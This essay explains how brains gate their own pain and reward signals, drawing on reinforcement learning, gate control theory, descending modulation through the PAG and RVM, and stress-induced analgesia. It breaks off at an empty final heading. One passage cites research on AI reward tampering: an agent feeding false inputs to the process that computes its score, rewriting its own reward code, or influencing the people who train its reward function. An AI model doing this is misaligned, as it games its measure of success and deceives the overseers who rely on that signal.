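# Why evolution let brains partially gate their own pain and reward signals

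## Pain, reward and three kinds of access to a feedback signal

Pain makes an animal stop what it is doing, protect the part that hurts and avoid the same harm later. Brains can also turn pain down or up before it has any of these effects. If an animal with a torn leg meets a predator and pain makes it stop to tend the leg, the predator catches it. An animal that could silence pain whenever it liked could escape, but it might then keep walking on the torn leg until it was ruined.

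There is evidence both that reducing pain can help an animal survive and that being unable to feel pain is harmful. *Shifting the Balance* (Chen and Heinricher, 2022) describes stress-induced analgesia, a reduction of pain under acute threat that lets an animal flee despite injuries that would normally hurt a great deal. *Pain* (Williams, 2023) argues that without any such adjustment, pain would disable an animal under attack. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) describes people born unable to feel pain. Damage to their skin and joints builds up, partly because they do not make the small shifts of posture that relieve pressure and restore blood supply, and they die early.

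The risk of predators can also make greater sensitivity useful. Williams reports an experiment in which fish hunted squid that had lost part of an arm. Injury normally makes a squid more sensitive, but squid that were under anaesthetic when they were injured did not become more sensitive. The sensitised squid were more watchful, defended themselves sooner and survived better. An injured animal may therefore need more sensitivity while watching for predators and less while fleeing.

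Nociception is the process by which the nervous system detects and signals actual or threatened tissue damage. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually results. Either can occur without the other. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives phantom limb pain as an example of pain that need not come from nociception, and automatic changes of posture as an example of nociception that can go unfelt. As Williams points out, researchers have only behaviour to judge from in other animals, so "pain" in a rat is always an inference.

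Pain and reward are feedback signals. They carry information about how well a learner is doing and change what it does later. A gate here means machinery that scales a feedback signal up or down before it affects experience, action and learning. The best-studied gate for pain has its output in the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), a region low in the brainstem with fibres running down to the spinal cord. According to Chen and Heinricher, this gate adjusts both the threshold for nociceptive signals (how strong a stimulus must be to get a response) and their gain (how steeply the response then grows). It can increase pain as well as reduce it; mild stress, for example, can make pain worse.

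### Reward, value and prediction error

The effect of a gate on learning is easiest to see in terms of reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning by trial and error. A learner, called the agent, takes an action in some state, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Pain counts as negative reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so it keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each state onward. This estimate is called the state's value. A visit to the dentist has a low reward but may have a high value, because it can prevent worse pain later.

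Values improve through prediction errors, the differences between what the agent expected and what it got. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way, the error is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and the agent adds some fraction of δ to V(s). (Most versions also discount later rewards, which makes no difference here.) de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. At first the sound predicts nothing, so its value is 0. The cheese brings a reward of 1 and the mouse expects nothing further, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the mouse learns from half of each error, the value of the sound rises to 0.5. The next time, δ is only 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. As the value approaches 1 the cheese stops being a surprise and learning stops with it.

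The same rule also works over long delays. Seymour, in *Pain*, asks how an animal could tell which of five actions was the mistake when the sequence ends in pain. Because the rule adjusts each state's value towards the value of the next state, the forecast of pain moves backwards over repeated trials until it reaches the earliest reliable warning. On Seymour's account, this forecasting is pain's main purpose. A child who touches a hot stove benefits a little from pulling the hand away and far more from avoiding stoves afterwards. The framework also fits the brain reasonably well. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) recounts imaging studies which found that the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers had thought of as reward areas, also take part in learning about pain.

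In Seymour's model, nociception is the sensory input and pain is the internal signal that drives learning. It is less clear whether that signal is always the pain a person consciously feels. Fast defensive reflexes use crude input from the spinal cord and brainstem, and the brain's several learning systems need not all use the same signal. Seymour argues that conscious pain drives at least some learning, since people who have felt it will avoid it in future, given the choice.

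If a thorn bush does damage that deserves a signal of −1, but a gate lets through only a fifth of it, the animal learns a value of −0.2 for the bush and goes back too readily. Seymour argues more generally that suppressing pain risks degrading the information it carries. But patients on opioid drugs can often still tell one painful stimulus from another while minding them less, which suggests that the brain can make pain less unpleasant and still keep some of the detail.

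### Why fitness cannot be the signal

Natural selection acts on fitness, an animal's expected reproductive success. An animal can't learn from fitness directly, without pain or pleasure in between, because no sense organ registers expected reproductive success. The nearest things it could observe are the birth and survival of its young, which come long after most of the actions that led to them. The most informative event is its own death, after which it can no longer learn.

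A video game supplies the player with points, but an animal must work out how good or bad things are from its observations alone (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026, *Homeostasis after injury*). Its brain must infer even the state of the animal's own injury from noisy evidence. In artificial intelligence, an engineer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to situations. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) attributes that role in animals to evolution over many generations.

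Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this division of labour precise. Take a learning agent, a range of environments in which it might live and a set of candidate reward functions. An agent that learns from reward function r in one of these environments produces a life history h, and a fitness function F scores the whole history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

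r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Evolution searches over r. The animal, within its lifetime, learns only the values that follow from the r it was born with.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, r* was not a copy of F. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them produced higher fitness than the best reward function based on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. The best was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and some agents with a strong reward for not being thirsty were rarely thirsty but had low fitness.

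Pain, like thirst in that little world, is a stand-in for something that matters later, and such stand-ins are sometimes wrong. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who hold that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited and do not pursue fitness as such. It gives the example that people whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients do not begin to find lettuce delicious. More learning does not fix the problem. De Font-Reaulx notes that learned values settle on the right target if the signal is correct on average, but not if it misleads systematically, as when sweetness stands in for healthy eating. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also points out that when all the other animals are learning too, the reward function that best serves fitness keeps changing, and evolution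 follows it slowly.

Even in an unchanged environment, a well-adjusted pain system gives many false alarms, because missing a real injury usually does much more harm than responding to a false one. Nesse and Schulkin call this the smoke detector principle. They add that selection shapes bodies for reproduction, not freedom from pain, so a useless ache doesn't prove that anything is broken.

De Font-Reaulx draws the stronger conclusion that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, not the thing an animal is after. In the standard theory, by contrast, the agent both learns from the reward number and tries to maximise it. The distinction between a signal and what it is evidence about is useful even without accepting the whole position, because turning down the pain in a torn leg does not mend the leg.

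### Reading, influencing and modifying

The claim that brains control their own pain can mean several different things, depending on the kind of access involved.

To *read* a feedback signal is to know its value. A person with a sprained ankle feels the pain and can report that it is getting worse. A program that writes software may have access to the number of tests its code has passed.

To *influence* a signal is to change the conditions it responds to. A person whose ankle hurts can take weight off it. A program scored on fixing a bug can fix it, as its designers intended, or feed false inputs to whatever computes its score. Both count as influence, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, class the false inputs as a form of reward tampering, which is an agent's interference with the process that computes its reward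 or the one that supplies its inputs.

To *modify* a signal is to change the signal itself, the rule that produces it or the record of it. Opioid drugs do this in the body. Chen and Heinricher report that these drugs relieve pain partly by acting directly in the RVM. The ankle remains as damaged as before. In software, the clearest case is an agent that rewrites the source code of its own reward function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists this as wireheading (getting the reward without the outcomes it was meant to track). The survey also lists an agent that influences the people whose judgements train its reward function. This case is borderline because the agent acts only on the people, but the rule changes as a result.

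Standard reinforcement learning theory defines reward as something the agent cannot modify. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent. That includes an animal's muscles and sense organs. It also includes the animal's reward, because the reward defines the task, even though the animal's body presumably computes it. The agent may know exactly how its reward works, just as someone can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it. This convention is sensible for stating a problem, but whether anything inside a real animal can alter its reward is a fact about its wiring that needs explaining.

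The answer also depends on which part of the animal we treat as the agent. The circuit that runs through the RVM modifies pain by changing the gain on nociceptive signals in the spinal cord, before they reach the brain. A person can't set that gain directly, but can influence it by getting into a situation or state of mind that affects the regions involved in fear, stress, attention and expectation, which feed into the circuit. For example, Chen and Heinricher report that animals of several species react less to noxious stimuli while they feed, and that the effect disappears when researchers block the RVM. The animal triggers this effect by eating, without deciding to reduce its pain.

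In Howard Fields's motivation-decision model, which Seymour summarises, the brain inhibits pain when a more important goal, such as escape or a large reward, competes with it. Circuits make this "decision" by weighing one signal against another, which requires no deliberation. The inhibition is not very selective, because the wiring for fast reflexes lies so early in the pain pathway that, on Seymour's account, the brain may be unable to hold back a reflex without also weakening the pain signal on its way up.

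A person who can reliably end a painful stimulus still only influences the gate. They can't set its gain directly, so they can't be sure whether having control will make the pain weaker or stronger. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* describes theories that disagree about this. Losing control might make pain worse because the whole situation becomes more unpleasant, or having control might make pain stronger because the person can do something useful about it.

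If pain is useful because it registers damage, why did brains evolve a gate that distorts it? And if that gate can block enough pain for an animal to run on a torn leg, why can't the animal use it at will? The same questions apply to reward, which brains seem to control even less.

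## How the brain's control over pain was discovered, and how it works

In 1946 most doctors thought of pain as a signal that travelled along a fixed line from the wound to the brain. The formal version, specificity theory, treated pain as a sense like sight or hearing, with its own nerve endings in the skin and its own route up the spinal cord. Fields, in *Setting the Stage for Pain*, traces the theory to the nineteenth century, when the physiologist Johannes Müller held that each sense has its own nerves. Max von Frey later matched each kind of nerve ending in the skin to a single sensation. If the theory were right, a worse wound should hurt more, and nothing between the wound and the brain should change how much it hurts.

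Surgeons knew that injuries do not always hurt. *Pain Sensitivity*, a history of medical beliefs about pain, cites John Erichsen's 1853 textbook, in which he wrote that soldiers often fail to notice injuries in the heat of battle. The French surgeon René Leriche described the same thing in the First World War and attributed it to a "mental factor". These were anecdotes, and the first systematic figures came from Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist who served with the US Army in Italy.

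### Beecher's wounded soldiers

Beecher's research began with morphine overdoses among wounded soldiers. In November 1943, in the cold Volturno valley, some wounded men began to breathe dangerously slowly after hospital staff warmed them, although they had received no morphine since they arrived. In his chapter of the U.S. Army Medical Department's *Surgery in World War II* (1955), Beecher explains that cold and shock had almost stopped the blood flow under their skin. The morphine injected on the battlefield stayed where it was and gave no relief, so medics injected more. When the men warmed up, they absorbed all of it at once, which was occasionally fatal. Beecher wanted to know whether wounded men needed so much morphine.

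He questioned 215 men at forward hospitals, mostly from the fighting around Anzio, Venafro and Cassino. Beecher (1946), in *Pain in men wounded in battle*, reports that he took cases in sequence as far as he could, provided that a man had one of five kinds of severe wound, was thinking clearly and was not in shock at the time. He asked whether the man had any pain as he lay there, then whether it was slight, moderate or bad, and then whether he wanted something for it. He avoided the word "morphine", because wounded men tended to take an offer of it as a sign that they were in a bad way. The U.S. Army Medical Department history breaks his counts down by wound:

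| Main wound | Men | No pain | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Wanted relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound fracture of a long bone | 50 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Extensive soft-tissue wound | 50 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Penetrating chest wound | 50 | 15 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Penetrating abdominal wound | 50 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 24 | 27 |
| Penetrating head wound | 15 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
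| All | 215 | 69 | 55 | 40 | 51 | 58 |

Almost a third of the men felt no pain, and 73% of the whole group (157 men) did not want pain relief. Severe pain was four times as common with abdominal wounds as with chest wounds. Beecher thought this might be because blood and the contents of the gut spill into the abdominal cavity.

Most of the men had already had morphine, which is the obvious alternative explanation. Beecher replied that morphine did not explain why some men hurt and others didn't. Among those who had received any, the men in severe pain had been given 30.5 mg on average and the men who wanted no relief 27.3 mg, with about the same time since the last dose. But medics presumably gave more morphine to men who complained more, so similar doses do not show that the drug did nothing. Beecher's discovery about cold skin also means that the time of an injection was a poor guide to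 how much of the drug had reached a man's blood.

Better evidence comes from 32 men who wanted no relief and had received no morphine. They may have gone without it because they never hurt much. If so, they are a poor guide to how common painless wounds are, but this would not change how severe their wounds were. The sample also leaves out anyone who died before reaching hospital or remained in shock, so the percentages apply only to clear-headed survivors, on average between 7 and 13 hours after they were hit.

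The men could still feel other pain. Beecher remarked that a man who felt nothing from his wound would protest as loudly as anyone else when a needle was put in clumsily. He concluded that the meaning of the wound made the difference. A wounded soldier was leaving a place where he might well have been killed and thought his troubles were about over, whereas a civilian hurt in a car accident had new troubles ahead.

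In 1956 Beecher compared wounded soldiers with 150 civilian men recovering from surgery. About a third of the soldiers wanted a narcotic, compared with more than four-fifths of the civilians, whose wounds were generally less extensive. The groups also differed in that the civilians had clean surgical wounds and had recently come round from an anaesthetic, while most of the soldiers already had morphine in their systems.

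Beecher's explanation fits less well with a 1982 study of patients at an emergency clinic. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005), 51 of 138 alert patients (37%) had felt no pain at the moment of injury. Pain usually began within an hour, but some patients felt none for nine hours or more. None of them expected to gain anything from being hurt. They were mostly embarrassed about looking careless or worried about losing wages. The study excluded life-threatening injuries, and its patients described the moment of injury, whereas Beecher asked soldiers how they felt hours later, so the two findings may have different causes. Still, an injury can evidently be painless at first even when the person isn't relieved to have escaped danger.

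### The gate control theory

Beecher's figures didn't show where in the nervous system pain stops corresponding to the wound. Other findings had raised the same puzzle. Fields describes experiments in which Ivan Pavlov regularly fed dogs after a noxious stimulus, until they salivated at it instead of whining and cowering. From 1943, surgeons cut connections in the frontal lobes of people with intractable pain. Afterwards the patients could still feel the pain and say where it was, but it no longer bothered them.

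In *Pain Mechanisms* (1965), the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall proposed a mechanism that might account for such cases. At the time, the main rival to specificity theory was pattern theory, which held that there are no special pain fibres and that pain arises when ordinary receptors fire intensely. Melzack and Wall drew on both theories and proposed a gate in the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord where the body's sensory fibres end.

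In the model, thick nerve fibres conduct quickly and respond to light touch, while thin fibres conduct slowly and respond to stronger, potentially harmful stimuli. Both excite the same transmission cells, or T cells, whose output leads to pain. A small inhibitory neuron sits next to the T cells, in a layer called the substantia gelatinosa. When this neuron fires, both kinds of fibre release less transmitter onto the T cells, and the gate closes. Thick fibres excite the inhibitory neuron and thin fibres suppress it. If someone bangs an elbow, the thin fibres open the gate. Rubbing the elbow then activates thick fibres, which partly close the gate again.

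The model also predicted that a light touch would hurt if thin fibres suppressed the inhibitory neuron strongly enough, because signals from the thick fibres would then reach the T cells at full strength.

Melzack and Wall proposed that the brain could also influence the gate, through what they called the central control trigger. Thick fibres conduct quickly, so their signals could travel up the back of the spinal cord to the brain, which could evaluate them and send signals down to the gate before the slower signals from the thin fibres arrived. Melzack later recalled that this loop through the brain had been his idea and that the spinal mechanism was Wall's.

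Most of the proposed wiring turned out to be wrong. According to Fields, physiologists later found many fibres that respond only to tissue-damaging stimuli, and equally selective neurons in the dorsal horn, so von Frey had been right to expect specialised fibres. Most neurons in the substantia gelatinosa excite other cells. The model required thin fibres to suppress the inhibitory neurons there, but there is no evidence that they do. The brain can also act on the spinal cord without first receiving a signal from the thick fibres.

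The prediction about touch was partly right, but the theory gave the wrong reason for it. Stimulating only the thick fibres of a healthy person causes tingling and never pain, unless the thin fibres have been active first, in which case it causes a burning pain. This pain comes from a lasting increase in the excitability of the T cells themselves, and the inhibitory neuron contributes little to it.

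In *The gate control theory of pain mechanisms*, Wall later conceded that the published diagram had "all the disadvantages of excessive clarity". *Pain modulation in the spinal cord*, a review, counts almost 16,000 citations of the 1965 article but says that it rested on very little data. The theory's practical results include transcutaneous electrical nerve stimulation, which treats pain by passing small currents through the skin. *A 5000-year overview of the history of pain through ancient civilizations* credits Melzack and Wall with showing that the nervous system can weaken a nociceptive signal as soon as it enters the spinal cord. Fields thinks that their idea of control from the forebrain has also held up, although in 1965 nobody knew which parts of the brain were responsible.

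### Driving reward and pain with electrodes

Reward researchers had already found that they could influence a feedback signal from inside the brain. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds implanted electrodes in the septal region, low in the front of rats' brains, and let the rats press a lever to stimulate themselves. In 1954 he and Peter Milner reported a rate of 1,920 presses an hour, or about one every two seconds, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). Olds and others soon announced they had found the brain's pleasure centres. Later neuroscientists have questioned this, since a rat might press a lever compulsively because it craves the stimulation, without enjoying it.

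No rats died in the original experiments, although in the popular version of the story they pressed the lever until they starved. The Next Web cites a 1971 study in which rats did seem to starve themselves by choosing stimulation over food. Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague had reported something similar in 1965. Their rats could get food for only one hour a day, and during that hour had to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation. Some chose stimulation and lost dangerous amounts of weight. So even a hungry rat can choose stimulation over food when it has to choose between them for a short period, but this experiment could not show whether a rat with food always within reach would starve.

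In 1969 David Reynolds used electrodes to study pain, much as Olds and Milner had used them to study reward. He put them in eight rats, in and around the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a region of the midbrain. In three of the rats, a continuous current stopped all reaction to noxious stimuli, and Reynolds then opened their abdomens without an anaesthetic. The rats could still move, so paralysis did not explain their lack of reaction. When he turned the current off, the reactions returned.

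Surgeons soon tried the method on people with intractable pain. Many patients reported relief, but nobody ran a blinded, placebo-controlled trial to measure how much of the relief came from the current. The stimulation also caused anxiety, distress and sometimes migraine-like headaches, and surgeons have largely stopped using it.

With the electrode, Olds and Milner's rats could change their reward signal directly by pressing a lever, without getting food, water or a mate. No wild animal can do this. Reynolds controlled the current to his rats' brains himself. A simple current cannot have supplied the mechanism that suppressed their pain, so that mechanism must already have been in the brain, with inputs of its own.

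### The brain's own opioids

In 1964 Kang Tsou and C. S. Jang injected small amounts of morphine into several regions of rabbits' brains and found that it had a powerful effect on pain only when it went into the PAG. Morphine and electrical stimulation seemed to act on the same mechanism, so morphine offered a way to find out what that mechanism was made of.

In 1973 three groups, led by Solomon Snyder, Eric Simon and Lars Terenius, showed that brain tissue contains receptors that bind opioid drugs. Candace Pert and Snyder did this with radioactively labelled naloxone, a drug that binds to opioid receptors without activating them. Animals seemed unlikely to have evolved receptors for chemicals from poppies, so researchers looked for molecules made by the brain that bind to the same receptors. In 1975 John Hughes, Hans Kosterlitz and their colleagues identified two in pig brains, each a chain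 of five amino acids, and called them enkephalins. Researchers later found others, including the endorphins, and these molecules are together called endogenous opioids.

Researchers could now use naloxone to test whether an effect on pain depends on endogenous opioids, because naloxone should remove any effect that does. Huda Akil, David Mayer and John Liebeskind tried this on rats in 1976 and found that naloxone reduced the relief from brain stimulation without abolishing it, so opioids were only part of the explanation. Peng, Jiao and colleagues (2023) report in *Bulbospinal nociceptive ON and OFF cells related neural circuits and transmitters* that the lower outer part of the PAG produces relief that depends on opioids, while the parts above it produce relief that does not. This may explain the 1976 result, since naloxone would block only some of the relief from an electrode that excited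 both areas.

In some patients naloxone blocked the relief from PAG stimulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because naloxone can also block placebo relief, and these patients knew they were receiving treatment.

### From the forebrain to the spinal cord

The PAG affects pain mainly through the RVM, lower in the brainstem. In the pathway Chen and Heinricher describe, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and areas of the cortex involved in attention, planning and bodily feeling (the anterior cingulate, the prefrontal cortex and the insula) send fibres to the PAG, the RVM or both. The PAG connects to the RVM, whose fibres end in the dorsal horn. Because these fibres act on the nociceptive signal so early, they can change both the strength of a pain and its unpleasantness. This control from the brain down to the spinal cord is called descending pain modulation.

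Experiments showed that the signal travels from the PAG through the RVM and then down the spinal cord. Injecting a local anaesthetic into the RVM abolished the pain relief produced by stimulating the PAG, as did cutting a bundle of fibres that runs down the side of the spinal cord.

In the early 1980s Fields and his colleagues began recording from single neurons in the RVM while they heated the tails of lightly anaesthetised rats. A rat flicks its tail away when the heat reaches a certain level. Just before the flick, some neurons stopped firing and others started. The researchers called the first group OFF cells and the second ON cells. A third group, the neutral cells, did not respond to the heat, and their role in pain is still unclear.

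As heat builds up on a rat's hind paw, the OFF cells stop firing a few hundred milliseconds before the leg muscle contracts. The ON cells begin their burst just after the OFF cells stop, and then the paw moves. The pause and the burst last from a few seconds to many minutes. According to Chen and Heinricher, the temperature at which the OFF cells pause correlates with the temperature at which the rat withdraws its paw, and larger ON-cell bursts correlate with more vigorous withdrawals.

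Direct interventions show that both cell types influence the rat's response. The correlations alone could not show this, because either type could have been registering a movement that other circuits had already started. When researchers prevent the OFF cells from pausing, the rat responds less or not at all. When they activate only the ON cells, it becomes more sensitive, and when they block ON cells in an animal that is already oversensitive, its sensitivity can return to normal. If researchers force both types to fire together, the OFF cells' effect dominates and the animal responds less. The two types hardly ever fire together naturally, because they normally alternate.

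Activity alternates between ON cells and OFF cells even when nothing is happening to the animal. A rat exposed to heat withdraws at a lower temperature when its ON cells are active than when its OFF cells are. Chen and Heinricher suggest that these small shifts help determine whether an animal reacts to a stimulus or carries on with what it is doing, such as feeding.

ON cells don't seem to silence OFF cells. Inactivating the ON cells leaves the OFF-cell pause unchanged, and the ON-cell burst almost always starts after the pause has begun. Something outside the RVM must trigger both the pause and the burst.

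### How opioids release the OFF cells

OFF cells pause because they receive GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. According to Peng and colleagues, opioids acting on mu receptors, the type that morphine mainly acts on, reduce the release of GABA from the nerve endings that contact OFF cells. With less inhibition, the OFF cells keep firing through a noxious stimulus that would otherwise have stopped them, and they continue to suppress transmission in the dorsal horn. Chen and Heinricher report that abolishing the OFF-cell pause in this way can eliminate an animal's response to a noxious stimulus. Opioids also inhibit ON cells directly, through mu receptors on those cells.

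If this account is right, blocking GABA should reduce pain responses without any opioid, and it does. Injecting bicuculline, which blocks one type of GABA receptor, into the RVM makes the OFF cells fire continuously for a long period, and the animal responds less to noxious stimuli. Injecting it into the lower outer PAG also raises OFF-cell activity and lowers ON-cell activity.

Opioid signals do not always reduce pain. About 86% of OFF cells carry another opioid receptor, the kappa receptor, compared with roughly 13% of ON cells. Peng and colleagues report that drugs acting on kappa receptors in the RVM suppress OFF cells directly and can make an animal more sensitive to touch. The brain also makes cholecystokinin, a molecule that counteracts opioids. A small dose of it in the RVM prevents opioids from activating OFF cells, and three times that dose activates ON cells and increases sensitivity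 to pain.

### Serotonin and noradrenaline

It is less clear how the RVM acts on the spinal cord. An early theory gave serotonin the main role. Stimulating the PAG or the RVM releases serotonin in the spinal cord, and drugs that block serotonin receptors there weaken the pain relief. But only about a fifth of RVM neurons contain serotonin, and these seem to be mostly neutral cells rather than ON or OFF cells. In one study of 25 neurons, 4 of the 8 neutral cells contained serotonin, but none of the 8 ON cells or 9 OFF cells did. Reviews still disagree about which types contain it. Chen and Heinricher place it in both ON cells and neutral cells, while Peng and colleagues cite some studies that found a little in all three types and others that found it only in neutral cells.

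Serotonin may matter more for increasing pain than for relieving it. In 2010 Feng Wei and colleagues used a genetic method to deplete serotonin in the rat neurons that run from the RVM to the spinal cord. Opioids still relieved acute pain, but inflammation and nerve damage heightened the rats' sensitivity to pain less than usual.

Noradrenaline comes mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that receives input from the PAG and exchanges signals with the RVM. Its fibres to the dorsal horn mostly inhibit nociceptive transmission. The PAG can therefore reduce pain through the locus coeruleus as well as through the RVM.

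Most fibres from the RVM to the spinal cord release GABA or glycine, another inhibitory transmitter, whether they increase pain or reduce it. An inhibitory fibre reduces pain if it contacts a neuron that passes the nociceptive signal on, and increases pain if it contacts one that holds the signal back. Chen and Heinricher count the exact connections in the dorsal horn among the main open questions.

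### How the same system amplifies pain

Researchers first called the circuit an analgesia system because stimulation and morphine had led them to it, but the ON cells do not fit that name. Noxious signals travel up from the spinal cord to a brainstem relay called the parabrachial complex, and from there to the RVM, where they contribute to the OFF-cell pause and the ON-cell burst. For the next few seconds or minutes, the animal reacts to weaker stimuli than before. This brief increase in sensitivity makes sense because an animal that has just stepped on something sharp may well be about to step on something else. In these cases, signals from the injury can adjust the gate without input from the amygdala or the cortex.

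After a more serious injury, the adjustment lasts much longer and changes over time. When researchers inflame a rat's paw with an irritant, the ON cells fire steadily for hours and the OFF cells are mostly silent. Blocking the RVM during this period brings the paw's sensitivity back towards normal. Some days later, the two cell types alternate again, although they still overreact when anything touches the paw. Blocking the RVM now doesn't help and can make the paw even more sensitive, because by this stage the RVM suppresses pain more than it increases it.

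Milena De Felice and colleagues found both effects in a single experiment on nerve injury, which Chen and Heinricher summarise. After the researchers tied off a spinal nerve, some rats became so sensitive that they reacted to a light touch, and others did not. Inactivating the RVM removed the sensitivity in the first group. In the second group it produced the sensitivity, and those rats also learned to avoid the place where the RVM had been inactivated. The injury had changed the second group's nociceptive pathways too, but descending inhibition had been hiding the effect.

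Something similar can happen after an ordinary recovery. An animal stops showing signs of pain, but a drug that blocks opioid receptors brings the heightened sensitivity back. The pathway must therefore still have been sensitised, with the animal's own opioids masking it. Chen and Heinricher argue that long-lasting pain can result when this masking fails. If they are right, some people with chronic pain after an injury may have no more tissue damage than people who recovered, and differ mainly in how well their brains suppress the signal.

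This is hard to check in people. Brain scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, and ON cells and OFF cells lie mixed together in the RVM, so researchers cannot tell from a scan showing activity there whether the brain is turning pain up or down. They rely almost entirely on rodents for the details.

Recent reviews have moved further from the idea of a single analgesia system. *The descending modulation of pain* (2025) describes distinct, interacting circuits whose combined output determines whether pain increases or decreases. Almeida and Tavares (2026), in *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States*, note that even the PAG contains groups of neurons with different and sometimes opposite effects. They also argue that the spinal cord, brainstem and forebrain continually influence each other, rather than higher regions simply controlling lower ones. In chronic pain, they often see a shift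 towards amplifying pain and a weaker ability to inhibit it, though not in every condition. Since the same region can increase pain in one state and reduce it in another, they think it is more useful to ask when the brain recruits a pathway, and what the animal gains from it, than whether the pathway generally inhibits pain.

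## When animals suppress pain: threat, injury and hunger

By the mid-1970s, researchers could suppress an animal's pain with an electrode in the brainstem or an injection of morphine. Wild animals encounter neither, so researchers began to look for the conditions that normally activate the same circuit. Lewis (1986), in *Neurochemical and Hormonal Mechanisms*, recounts that in 1976 two groups found that stress was one such condition. Both wondered whether the body's newly discovered opioids were responsible. Huda Akil's group gave rats intermittent electric shocks to the feet for 30 to 60 minutes. The rats became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioid receptors prevented this change. The other group, which tried several kinds of stress, doubted that opioids could explain the results.

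It was also unclear why stress should reduce pain. Zelikowsky and Fanselow point out in *Conditional Analgesia, Negative Feedback, and Error Correction* that although nobody doubted pain was useful, the idea that suppressing it could be equally useful was new.

### Pain for recovery, fear for defence

Patrick Wall, who had proposed the gate control theory with Melzack, suggested part of an answer in 1979. He argued that pain is more like hunger and thirst than like seeing or hearing. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and pain makes it rest and protect an injury while it heals. Pain usually comes too late to prevent the damage that caused it, but it can stop the animal from making the damage worse.

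Times Higher Education reports that Wall, in his later work, gave the example of a twisted ankle, which hurts until it has recovered. The pain keeps strain off the joint. Wall also described a Canadian girl who was born unable to feel pain. Her family watched her carefully for burns and broken bones, but she died at 22 of an infection of the bone marrow, which bacteria can reach from damaged joints.

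If pain mainly serves recovery, it can be delayed until the animal is safe. Robert Bolles and Michael Fanselow developed this idea in *A perceptual-defensive-recuperative model of fear and pain* (1980). They treated fear and pain as separate systems that compete for control of behaviour, whereas many psychologists had thought of fear as a learned form of pain. In their model, pain from an injury makes an animal rest and tend its wounds, while fear of an expected injury makes it freeze or flee. Each system inhibits the other, but fear takes priority and suppresses pain by releasing endorphins.

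Suppose a rat returns to a place where something attacked it. In the perceptual phase, it recognises the place and expects another attack. This expectation starts the defensive phase, in which the rat is afraid, freezes and becomes less sensitive to pain. Once the danger has passed and the fear subsides, pain returns, and in the recuperative phase the rat licks its wounds. On this account, the loss of pain is a defensive response, like freezing, and expecting an attack is enough to cause it.

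Zelikowsky and Fanselow describe a 1982 experiment in which Fanselow and a colleague tested the model. The researchers injected dilute formalin, an irritant, into rats' hind paws, which the rats then lifted and licked. The rats licked less when the researchers presented a signal that the rats had learned to fear. When the researchers also gave them naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors much as naloxone does, the rats licked their paws again despite the signal. Fear must therefore have reduced the licking at least partly through the rats' own opioids, and not only by making the rats freeze, which would also keep them from licking.

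### How fear limits learning

A gate that suppresses pain also changes what an animal learns from it. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for learning about signals such as a tone that comes before a shock:

ΔV = α(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly the animal expects the shock when it hears the tone, λ is the strength of the shock, and α is the speed of learning. The difference λ − V is a prediction error, as in reinforcement learning.

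Fanselow proposed that the brain subtracts the expected shock from the actual one by suppressing pain. If a tone precedes a shock with a strength of 1, each pairing might close half the gap between that strength and V, the strength the rat expects. At first the tone means nothing to the rat, so it feels the whole shock and V rises to 0.5. The next time, the tone frightens the rat, its opioids remove half of the shock's effect and V rises only to 0.75. As V approaches 1, fear suppresses nearly all of the pain and the rat stops learning.

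Zelikowsky and Fanselow review several findings that support this. Rats given naloxone during training became more afraid of the place where they received shocks, as if the shocks had been stronger. Rats that were already insensitive to pain did not learn to fear a signal paired with a shock. Rats normally prefer shocks that come with a warning, but naloxone removed this preference, perhaps because the warning no longer let them reduce the pain in advance.

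The proposal also makes the gate look less harmful to learning. An animal that felt only a fifth of the pain from a thorn bush would learn too little about thorns if the gate simply removed the rest, but it loses little if the rest is pain it already expected. Learning suffers when something other than the thorns caused the fear. A rat that has learned to fear a tone learns little about a light when researchers present the two together before a shock, an effect psychologists call blocking. Outside the laboratory, an animal already afraid of one danger might fail to notice what else is hurting it.

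### Opioids and other ways to suppress pain

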